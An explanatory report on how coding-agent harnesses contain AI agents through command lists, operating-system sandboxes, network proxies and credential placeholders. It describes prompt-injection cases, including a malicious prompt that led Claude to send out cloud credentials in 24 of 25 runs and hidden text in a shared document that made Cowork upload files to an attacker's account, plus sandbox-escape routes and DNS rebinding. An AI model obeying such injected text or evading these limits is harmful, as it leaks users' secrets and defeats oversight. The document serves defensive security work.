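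In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 allow patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting their punctuation. The prompts continued, so the developer replaced the list with one broad permission. The developer adds that a prompt on a line that joins several commands doesn't prove the patterns failed, since changing folders can require separate permission. In practice, deny lists tend to be too short, and allow lists tend to become too permissive because frustration with prompts pushes users toward the broad rules that Formal warns about.

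### The case for keeping lists

Lists are better suited to preventing accidents than attacks. A model that isn't trying to get around a rule will mostly write a command in its usual form, which is the form the rule's author will have thought of. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It describes a deny rule as covering the form that Claude usually produces and says the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Hermes, one of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, that stay in force even when the user has turned off approvals. They are a sensible precaution against a model that uses the obvious command to destroy a disk, though they can't cover every way to do it.

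Lists also take little compute, because matching text needs no model call. Matching gives the same result every time, and developers can test a rule before relying on it. Codex lets them attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and checks the examples when it loads the rules. They can also attach a reason to each rule, and OpenAI advises them to suggest an alternative when they forbid a command. A cooperative agent can then use the alternative instead of looking for a way around the rule.

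Refused commands can also reveal problems if they are logged. Codex can export its approval decisions to a company's logs, and a hook (a program that the harness calls at set points) can make a similar record. An administrator who saw ten refused deletions in a row could infer that the agent had misunderstood something or that an attacker had compromised it.

It is harder to establish whether lists make unwanted commands less likely overall. Formal expects that they do, since Claude would presumably write an ordinary download command more often than a build command that hides a download, but found no good way to quantify the reduction. Chen and Lin's percentages don't measure it either, because they describe gaps in the lists and not how often agents use those gaps.

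*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of written rules and compared its effect with that of an enforced gate. Because of a script error, the gate was always on at the three network boundaries in the test, so the results can't show whether the written rules alone changed what the agents did there. They do show that written rules can worsen an agent's work, since Codex's score on hidden tests of its code fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent with the file in place.

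A direct way to measure the effect of command lists would be to give agents the same tasks with and without a list and count the harmful effects. Counting harmful commands instead would be misleading, because an agent that is refused one command often tries another.

### Narrower tools and fixed tiers

A harness can avoid some guesswork by giving the model narrower tools than the shell. Claude Code has 43 tools by Barbaste and colleagues' count, including separate ones for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages. These three have defined fields, so the harness doesn't have to infer a file's path or a website's name from a shell command. When a file is read through a link, Claude Code checks the locations of both the link and the file it points to. A rule for web pages can name a permitted site, whereas Anthropic calls shell rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile".

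The narrow tool does little good if the agent can still run any shell command, because it can then still fetch any page. Claude Code lets users deny the shell altogether, and the harness then removes it from the list of tools that the model receives. This closes most of the gaps described above, but the agent loses the advantage that Mak and colleagues measured for the shell over a fixed catalog. Denying the shell makes most sense for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about a codebase.

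Fixed permission tiers are a compromise between writing dozens of rules and approving everything. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for Codex. One keeps commands read-only, another allows writing in the project and in temporary folders, and the third, which has "danger" in its name, removes the sandbox's limits. Gemini CLI has four modes, from planning without changes to approving everything automatically. Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, gives each of its profiles a safety label. It labels a planning agent as safe and an agent that accepts all edits as destructive.

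Permission tiers can also depend on an agent's role. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a system in which each agent's definition specifies its role, tools and permission tier, and ordinary code checks the definition before the model starts. A reviewing agent could then have no tool for writing files, regardless of its instructions. Few projects seem to declare such limits. Madatha found them in under 1 percent of 6,145 public agent configuration files, compared with 33 percent of the files that configure GitHub's automation service. The exact share is uncertain because the program that searched the files was unreliable and found only 31 real cases.

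If a harness enforces a "read-only" tier by permitting only commands it classifies as read-only, the tier has all the weaknesses of an allow list and may not prevent every write. Codex instead uses the operating system to enforce its profiles. The University of Vermont similarly tells its Claude Code users that Claude Code itself evaluates permission rules, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox.

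## October 2025 onward: operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a process can access. The harness starts the shell under a set of limits, and the operating system refuses any read, write or connection outside them, for the shell and for every program it starts. The limits apply regardless of the command's text, so nobody has to predict what `npm test` will do. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, added one in version 2.0 at about the same time.

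Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* attributes the change to overly broad allow rules. Users had allowed whole shells, or harmless-looking programs like `find`, which gave the agent more power than they intended. Rather than build a much finer-grained allowlist, Cursor chose to let commands run automatically in a sandbox without network access.

The limits also have to be enforced somewhere the agent can't reach. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four general-purpose assistants and found that all of them checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who takes over such an assistant through its input may be able to take over the check as well. Operating systems avoid this with a kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Ordinary programs can open a file or a connection only through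 a system call to the kernel, which can deny it.

### The mechanisms

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed all use Seatbelt. Apple introduced it in 2007 and has discouraged new uses since deprecating it in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it. The harness writes a profile that specifies which files and system calls a command may use, and the profile applies to the command and all its descendant processes. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor rejected the alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

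A process under Seatbelt still shares the Mac's kernel and system services with other processes. Some of those services can start programs or read the clipboard at any process's request, so a profile that covers only files doesn't block those actions. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, Zed's profile permits only the services that developer tools need.

Linux offers several mechanisms, and harnesses combine them. A namespace gives a process its own view of the system's files, processes and network. Bubblewrap is a program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. The command and its children can access only what the harness exposes, typically the whole disk as read-only and the project folder as writable. The rules are set when the sandbox starts, so Zed warns that they may not protect a sensitive folder that the agent creates later. A path can also change to point to a different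 folder between the user's approval and the start of the command. Zed guards against this by keeping a reference to the folder itself instead of its name.

Landlock lets an ordinary program give up access to files, for itself and for every process it later starts. Newer versions also cover some network connections and some communication between processes. Seccomp filters system calls, and child processes inherit the filter. It can block network calls entirely, but it can't easily tell which file a call refers to, so developers pair it with Landlock. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used both on Linux in November 2025, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap. Cursor built its own combination of Landlock and seccomp because no existing project could hide the files that users had told the agent to ignore.

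With all of these, a flaw in the shared kernel can let a process escape. Google's gVisor reduces that risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the real one. Every process in the container makes its system calls to gVisor. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in claude.ai. That code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. The user's files aren't there, so the container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) notes that gVisor slows system calls and can cause problems for build tools that depend on fine details of the kernel.

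A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel and disk. Every process started inside it stays there, and a process that gains administrator rights controls only the virtual machine. An agent inside can still damage any folder the user shares with it and misuse any network access it has. It could also escape through a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine.

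Sandboxing on Windows has lagged behind. Cursor and Zed run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, because Windows's own sandboxing mechanisms suit browsers better than developer tools. Codex does have a native Windows sandbox, though.

### A test run inside the limits

If a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and the agent requests `npm test`, the harness starts the shell under the sandbox's limits. The same limits apply to npm, the test program and any processes they start.

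The tests can read the project's source code and libraries stored elsewhere on the disk, because by default a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer. They can also write a report to the project folder. If a planted line tries to delete photos from the developer's home folder, the operating system blocks it. A test that contacts an outside service also fails unless the user has approved the address, because the sandbox's only network connection is through an outbound proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination.

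If the model attributes a command's failure to the sandbox based on the errors, it may request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code passes that request to the user.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's access keys, and that an agent free to change any file could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. With the default settings, the agent can read many secrets, so the network limits are what mainly protects them. Users can also block the agent from reading anything in the home folder except the project.

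A sandbox with default settings would have blocked the upload of stolen cloud credentials to an unknown address in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, but Claude Code would then have asked the user whether to allow that address. The employee, who had just pasted in the attacker's prompt, might well have agreed. A company can prevent this with a setting that refuses unapproved addresses without asking.

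The sandbox also doesn't protect the project's own files. In *Limit auto-sandbox commands*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user objected that the agent could delete files in the workspace without asking, even though the allow list didn't include the deletion command. Version control can't restore files that were never committed, and many projects contain such files.

### What the 84 percent measures

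In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. A developer who would otherwise answer 194 prompts a day would answer about 31. At ten seconds per prompt, this would take about five minutes a day instead of 32.

Much of the fall follows from the sandbox's design. In its automatic mode, Claude Code stops asking about most commands that it can run inside the sandbox's limits, so the figure mainly measures how much of the Anthropic staff's work fits within those limits. Other users may do more work that doesn't fit. Betts and colleagues report a smaller effect for Cursor, whose sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, but the two companies probably started with different rules about when to ask.

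Neither company counted harmful actions. The sandbox surely prevents some, because the operating system blocks writes outside the project even if nobody notices the danger. Inside the project, harmful actions could increase, because commands that a person used to see, however briefly, now run unseen. The remaining prompts are also riskier on average, because most of them ask for something outside the limits. Reading 31 prompts more carefully than 194 would add to the sandbox's protection, but if people keep approving by habit, each careless approval is riskier than before. Anthropic could check whether people read more carefully by comparing response times and refusals with the sandbox on and off.

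### Sandlock

Wang (Multikernel Technologies) and Zheng (University of California, Santa Cruz) built Sandlock for the short commands that agents run on developers' own Linux machines. An agent may run dozens of these commands a minute, and many developers lack administrator rights, so Sandlock needs neither those rights nor a container image.

Sandlock turns limits that are known before the command starts, such as which folders it may write to, into Landlock and seccomp rules that the kernel enforces alone. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection, so the program can't substitute another address after the check. If neither the kernel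 rules nor the supervisor can decide reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

The supervisor can also hold a command's file changes in a separate layer until the harness keeps or discards them. The harness can tighten the limits during a run, for example by cutting off the network once installation ends and tests begin. It can also split a task into stages, so that one stage reads private data without a network connection while another has the connection but not the data. Wang and Zheng rely on the kernel's limits to contain commands, and treat a program's name, such as curl, only as a warning sign that the harness may act on.

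In their threat model, Wang and Zheng assume that an attacker may influence the code or data inside the sandbox, but that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness can be trusted. They exclude kernel flaws, attackers who already have administrator rights on the machine, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. For hostile customers who share one machine, they recommend small virtual machines instead.

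They measured the delay on a computer with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, bringing the total to about 6. Docker, the common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They put start-up time at roughly 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for the small virtual machine Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond start-up would add nine seconds of waiting per minute, compared with about a fifth of a second for Sandlock. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole session would avoid most of that delay.

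Once running, the Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it ran at about 76 percent of its unsandboxed speed. When the supervisor had to check network messages, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay compared with the time a language model call takes.

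Redis is a convenient test, but it is not much like a coding agent. It is a single long-running server, and Wang and Zheng ran it with fixed rules only. They did not time a software build in which the supervisor handles every file write, which is closer to an agent's ordinary work. They also ran ten protection checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten gave the result the policy required. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they give little indication of how well the sandbox would resist a deliberate attack.

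### Claude Code's sandbox and Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Sandlock's threat model assumes that the harness can be trusted, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this assumption is hard to meet. In Claude Code, the harness runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access and decides for each command whether to apply the limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a click by a tired user can lead the harness to run a command without those limits, in which case even the strongest kernel rules offer no protection.

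Companies can turn off the model's ability to request such exceptions, but commands on a separate exclusion list still run outside the sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules instead, according to Anthropic's documentation. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop.

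A virtual machine sets the fixed limits on Claude Cowork, which is made for office workers. It contains only two of the computer's folders, the one the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords and keys stay outside. For each shared folder, Cowork can allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. The last option addresses the complaint of the Cursor user who feared losing files in the workspace.

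In the first version, the agent loop itself ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help diagnose the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines whatever code the agent runs. That seems right for shell commands, but Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, out of the virtual machine. Their security now depends on the user or the company installing only trustworthy ones.

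The virtual machine takes more resources to start and prevents a company's security software from monitoring what happens inside it. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July 2026 that researchers had shown how Cowork could reach files on the Mac outside the virtual machine, and that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem. Anthropic says that in its own products, well-tested components such as hypervisors and gVisor have held up, while the parts it built around them have failed.

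### Harm before and after the sandboxed command

Vulnerability reports published in 2026 describe two ways a project's code can run outside the sandbox even when the sandbox works as designed.

Code can run before the agent does anything, as it did when Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had trusted the folder. A sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't help because the harness starts this code itself, so the harness has to wait for the user's consent before starting it. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

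Code can also run outside the sandbox after the sandboxed command has finished, because trusted programs there may later run code from files the agent wrote in the project folder. Pillar Security found problems of this kind in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors released patches, and Google downgraded the two reports it received.

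The `npm test` example carries the same risk. An agent could change a test file while staying within its limits, and the developer could later run the tests from an ordinary terminal, where the changed code would have full access. The code may even run before the developer starts the tests, since some editors automatically run parts of a project to analyze it.

Harness developers can protect the files that are most likely to run on their own. Cursor stops sandboxed commands from changing certain editor settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Zed blocks changes to a project's Git data even if the user approves broader write access. Neither company can protect every file this way, because the agent's job is to write code that someone will run. Zed advises users to review the agent's changes before committing them, which brings back human review, but of the finished work instead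 of each command.

### Broken builds and users who turn it off

Many developer tools need to write outside the project folder or communicate with other programs on the machine. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, a program that watches files for changes. kai_kou's *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった* reports that the sandbox blocks server-management tools and company scripts because they write to other folders. Users can permit those folders one by one. A later version of Claude Code also lets users allow all writes and restrict only the network, which fixes more builds but removes one of the two limits that Anthropic calls necessary.

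In the Cursor forum thread, one user reported that a common package manager had twice leaked so much memory in the sandbox that the computer had to be shut down. Another found that commands for Microsoft's .NET tools timed out, and a third said the only ways around the permission errors were to allow everything or approve each command by hand. These complaints don't show how common the failures are, but they explain why some users wanted the old allow list back.

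The agent also wastes effort if it doesn't understand the limits. In Cursor's tests, agents kept repeating a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor changed the harness so that the result shows which restriction blocked the command and sometimes suggests requesting more access. The agents then recovered much better. Sandboxing also slows some steps. On Linux, the slowest step for Cursor's sandbox is finding and covering the files that the user wants hidden.

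Turning on a sandbox can require loosening another protection. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, began restricting namespaces for ordinary users in 2023 because attackers had exploited them. The restriction can stop bubblewrap from working. Anthropic and Zed tell affected users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's guide offers a setting that lifts the restriction for the whole machine.

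When Betts and colleagues described the rollout, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. The rest may include requests from people who had turned the sandbox off or never turned it on, and from companies that had not yet received it.

### Defaults in late 2026

Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Agenten-Sandbox* that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. Whether the sandbox protects a typical user depends on the default setting.

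OpenAI's Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, limiting writes to the workspace and blocking network access. Cursor runs the agent's commands in a restricted environment by default, according to its *Terminal*. Zed turned on its sandbox for all users in release 1.14, in the summer of 2026. Cowork's virtual machine is part of the product.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that individual and team plans would rely by default on a reviewing model instead. The GitHub Copilot app's sandbox is also off by default, and GitHub (2026) still labeled the feature a public preview in September.

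The products also differ in what they do when the operating system can't provide the sandbox, for instance because bubblewrap is missing. Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. Zed may do the same on Linux, with the warning in the command's output. The Copilot app reports an error and doesn't run the command.

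## 2025 to 2026: curl and control of outbound network traffic

A sandbox can cut an agent's commands off from the network completely, but much coding work needs some connection, if only to install a library. Once a developer permits outbound traffic (connections opened from the agent's environment to other machines), someone has to decide where it may go and what it may contain. Much of the early attention went to the program curl.

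### Why curl stands out

A single curl command can contact any address, send a file or an access key, and download code to run. An attacker can therefore use curl for exfiltration (sending data somewhere it isn't permitted to go) or to download hostile programs, without needing a flaw in curl itself.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of exfiltration. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, a problem report that a stranger may have written. In the report, an attacker claims that a script causes an error and asks the reader to run it. The one-line script uses curl to send details of the project's latest change to a server the attacker chose. Running a script to reproduce an error is ordinary debugging, so the agent has an innocent reason to comply.

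Claude Code doesn't approve curl automatically. Anthropic says that in manual mode, the user can approve a curl command once or save a rule that allows curl from then on. Such a rule covers uploads as well as downloads. Users have a strong incentive to save one because agents call curl often.

### Downloading a script and running it

Many projects tell users to install software by fetching a script with curl and passing it straight to the shell, a practice security specialists have long disliked. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, argues that agents make it worse. An agent may run dozens of commands per task with nobody reading them, and it may follow an install instruction from a README that an attacker wrote. The script then runs with the developer's access. It is also never saved to a file first, so nobody can inspect it before it runs, and the server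 can send different scripts to different visitors.

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wrote a hook for Claude Code that blocks this pattern. The hook parses each command into a syntax tree, rather than searching its text, and looks for a download program whose output goes to a shell. In a test of seven commands, it blocked all five that matched the pattern and allowed the two that didn't. The test shows that the rule works as written on commands Monperrus chose, but it doesn't measure how much remote code an agent would still run in other ways.

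When the hook blocks a command, it returns an instruction to download the script, inspect it and then run it. Monperrus admits that the saved script is still untrusted code. However, the agent or the developer can now read it as a file. An agent is probably more likely than a hurried person to read a 300-line install script, although an attacker could also put instructions for the model in those lines. Comparing the script with a published checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would be a stronger test. But few projects publish one, and an attacker who controls the server may be able to change both the script and the checksum.

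Package managers such as npm also download code and run it, since a package can include a script that runs during installation. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages and stole cloud keys from developers' machines. It also planted hooks to run itself again whenever a developer opened a project or started an AI coding session. A ban on curl would not have stopped the infected packages, because they arrived through the normal installer.

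### Blocking the program doesn't block the connection

Some developers deny curl by name. Anthropic suggests this as one option, together with the built-in web-fetching tool, which a user can limit to named sites. A cooperative model will generally use the permitted tool instead. But the rule has the same gaps as other deny rules, and an agent with a shell can still reach any address through other programs.

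Those other programs are hard to remove from a developer's machine. Python, Node and most other language runtimes can open network connections, as can Git, package managers and database clients. Code in a test file can too. Rules that allow curl only for certain addresses are also unreliable, because the same request can take several forms and a permitted address can redirect to another site.

A control can identify a program more reliably when the program opens a connection. OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that NVIDIA started, does this. According to Red Hat, a software company that helps maintain it, OpenShell finds the program file behind each connection, checks the file's fingerprint, and can let the agent's own program reach GitHub while refusing curl. Renaming curl doesn't change its fingerprint. But Python's fingerprint is the same for every script it runs, so a rule that lets Python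 connect allows both a build script and a script that sends out passwords. Program rules work best for programs with a narrow job. For example, a rule could allow only Git to contact the company's code server.

### Four levels of control

Web requests follow a standard format called HTTP. A request has a host, such as `api.example.com`, a path that identifies something on that host, and a method that specifies the kind of operation. GET is normally used to fetch data and POST to submit it. Most services also require a credential, usually a key or token, that identifies the account behind the request.

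Suppose an agent uploads a customer list to a service that the developer also uses for the project, but places it in a stranger's account. A control could look at the upload at four levels:

| Level | What the control can check | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Program name | The name of the program, for example curl | A ban on curl stops it only if the agent uses curl. |
| Destination host | `api.example.com` | It goes through, because the project needs this host. |
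| Method and path | POST to the service's upload address | It fails if the project never uploads files, and otherwise goes through. |
| Credential | The key for the stranger's account | It fails, because the key isn't the developer's. |

In Codex cloud, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, a user can limit the agent to GET and two related methods, which blocks ordinary uploads. However, a request's method does not always show whether it uploads data. Git uses POST both to download a project over the web and to upload changes, and only the path distinguishes the two. Akamatsu notes in *Action Items for Agent Platform Security* that even a GET request can leak private data to whoever runs the server, because the request's address can contain that data.

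In May 2026, Codex gained rules that run on the user's own machine and match outbound requests by both HTTP method and URL path. According to *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026), teams previously had to add their own proxy or accept rules that applied only to whole hosts.

Checking the credential would still miss an upload made under the developer's own account. For example, an agent could use the developer's token to post a secret in a public comment, where the attacker could read it. Path rules could block that, so the levels are more useful together. Each extra level also adds maintenance. A list of hosts may last for months, but a path rule can fail as soon as the service changes its URL paths.

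### How an outbound proxy works

An outbound proxy can record traffic as well as allow or refuse it. In Claude Code, the sandbox blocks all outbound traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, and programs get the proxy's address from environment variables.

When an agent uses curl to contact a documentation site, curl sends the proxy a request to connect to that host. The proxy checks the hostname against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the site is on neither list, Claude Code by default prompts the user or has a reviewing model decide, depending on the mode. If the site is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP address, connects to it, and passes data in both directions.

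Some programs ignore the variables that point to the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic lists plain ssh, which opens a shell on another machine, and most database clients among them. This is safe, but it pushes users to run those tools outside the sandbox. The proxy also doesn't cover Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

### What encryption hides from the proxy

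Nearly all web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. Curl sets up the encryption directly with the website, so the proxy passes along data that it can't read. The proxy can record the host that curl asked for, when the connection took place and how much data went each way, but it can't check the request's method, path or credentials, or any file transferred.

Even the host name can be wrong, because the program inside the sandbox supplies it. Anthropic warns that hostile code could name an allowed host and reach a different one through the same shared service. For stronger protection, it advises companies to use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

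A decrypting proxy makes two encrypted connections, one with the program and one with the website, and reads the traffic in between. For this to work, programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Programs that accept only the website's certificate will not connect. The proxy also handles every password and private document that passes through it, so a flaw in the proxy or careless logging could expose them all. Claude Code's built-in proxy can decrypt traffic, but the setting is experimental and off by default.

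### Why name lookups need control

Before a program can connect to a named host, a computer has to look up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup sends the name out over the network, normally reaching a server chosen by the domain's owner. A sandboxed program that could look up any name could therefore send out small amounts of data in the names. Claude Code's proxy blocks this route by checking each name against the allowlist before looking it up.

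The address a name resolves to also needs checking, because an allowed name can point to an address inside the user's own machine or network. Many cloud servers have a special local address that gives credentials to programs running on them. Claude Code refuses to connect when a name resolves only to addresses on the machine itself or to special addresses like this one. It does allow connections to a company's private network through an allowed name, which developers need for internal tools. Codex's network proxy also blocks private addresses, unless the user makes an exception.

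A domain's owner can also use DNS rebinding, which means giving a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a different one when the program connects. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because complete protection would require the connection to use the exact address that passed the check. With Sandlock's supervisor, the connection does use that address.

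Private networks can be a serious gap even when nobody tampers with a lookup. Codex cloud can join a company's private network through Tailscale, a tool for linking machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale as saying that Codex could reach "nearly everything" on that network by default. Tailscale advises giving the agent a separate identity with its own rules. Otherwise, the agent has the same access as the person who created its key.

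### Credentials stolen in 24 of 25 runs

Anthropic has described two leaks that a control at the right level would have prevented. One was the theft of credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the February 2026 exercise. An employee pasted in a researcher's malicious prompt, which told Claude to encode the credentials and send them out in a POST request. Claude obeyed in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's training and classifiers (models that look for suspicious behavior) depend heavily on what the user wants. Here the user had pasted in the instructions, so Anthropic says there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch." It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. This may be a little generous to Claude, since a cautious contractor could have asked why setting up a project required sending keys to a stranger. But the comparison is reasonable for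 the average contractor, and a company can't rely on every contractor being cautious.

A rule restricting which hosts could be contacted would have stopped the upload, unless someone approved the address when asked. A proxy that searched outgoing data for text resembling a key would have been less reliable, because the encoding changed how the keys looked.

The prompt was still a risk after the exercise. Researchers shared it in Slack, the company's chat system, where a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read messages. The researchers then added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

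### Files sent out through an approved domain

The other case involved Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine could contact only approved domains. One of them was `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's service.

PromptArmor, a security company, found a way to misuse that permission. Willison (2026) summarized the attack on January 14 in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A document in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork looked like instructions to help Claude with a task, but it also contained hidden text and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the hidden text, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

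The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor documented the attack two days after Cowork's release, but the weakness predated Cowork. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a similar route in Claude Code the previous October, and Anthropic hadn't fixed it.

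Removing the domain from the list would have disabled Cowork, so Anthropic began checking the credential instead of the host. The virtual machine receives a session-specific token when it starts a session. A new proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender.

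Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request can be identified as coming from a Cowork session. On Anthropic's servers, an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same as any other customer's upload. However, the proxy shares the virtual machine with the code it is meant to restrict, so a program that gained administrator rights there could presumably interfere with it.

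### Allowing a domain allows its functions

After the Cowork case, Anthropic stopped thinking of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function a program can reach there. Cowork's permission to call the model had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account.

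By the same reasoning, some common allowlists look permissive. OpenAI's preset list for Codex cloud contains about 70 domains that developers use to download software. It includes GitHub, GitLab and `google.com`, which also let people store files, publish text or receive messages. Anthropic's documentation gives GitHub as an example of a broad domain that could let data out. A developer who adds GitHub to download libraries also allows uploads to it, unless another rule limits the method, path or credential.

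Permission given to one tool can also extend to others. If a Claude Code user lets the web-fetching tool read a site without asking for approval, the sandbox adds that site to the allowlist for shell commands. The user may have meant only to let Claude read some pages, but any sandboxed program can then connect to the site and send it data.

When Claude Code asks about a new host, a user who answers "yes" allows it for the rest of the session, and a user who chooses not to be asked again allows it in later sessions as well. When the sandbox and the reviewing model are both in use, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, the reviewing model considers them together with the command, and any approval ends when the command does. This seems clearly better for a site that the agent needs only once, though it requires extra model calls.

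An approved server may also connect to other servers. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let an agent send data through an approved server to unapproved destinations.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Agents need credentials to fetch private code, open change requests and call paid services. Several products now keep these credentials outside the sandbox and have the proxy add them to permitted requests, so the agent never has them and can't send them out.

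Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how Docker's sandboxes let programs use a GitHub token without the token entering the sandbox. The user stores the token in the operating system's password store. Programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder, which they put in their requests in place of the token. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts each request and, if it is going to one of GitHub's listed domains, replaces the placeholder with the real token. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it anywhere else.

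Claude Code has an optional version of the same design. The proxy must decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder, so the user has to turn decryption on. If the user forgets, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks. But if the user doesn't state which hosts should receive a credential, the proxy adds it to requests for every domain on the sandbox's allowlist, and a GitHub token could reach an unrelated site. For a credential inside a larger file, the user can write a pattern that marks the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default.

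Exchanging a placeholder for the real key is more complicated with Amazon's cloud service, because a program uses its secret key to sign the contents of a request and doesn't send the key itself. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so Claude Code's proxy has to compute a new one with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, including uploads sent in pieces, so those requests fail.

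Cloud services use the same idea. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy on Anthropic's servers attaches the user's GitHub credential to requests, and the virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version for companies that run other people's agents. Code outside the sandbox holds the secrets and adds them to outgoing requests.

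Placeholders would have made the theft in the February exercise harmless, because Claude would have sent out a useless string. The Cowork attack didn't need a stolen credential, since the attacker wanted files and supplied their own key. A proxy like Docker's might still have helped, because it overwrites the login header on requests to a service it manages. It should have replaced the attacker's key with the user's, which would have put the files in the user's own account.

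An agent can misuse a credential even if it can't read it. If a developer's token can delete a project, the proxy will add the token to a deletion request just as it would to any other request, so the credential's permissions still need limits. In cloud sessions, Anthropic's GitHub proxy also rejects attempts to delete a branch, which is a separate line of work in a project.

Short-lived credentials limit how long they can be misused, but an hour may be enough time for an attack. Akamatsu mentions an intrusion in which an attacker with help from a language model went from first access to administrator rights in about eight minutes.

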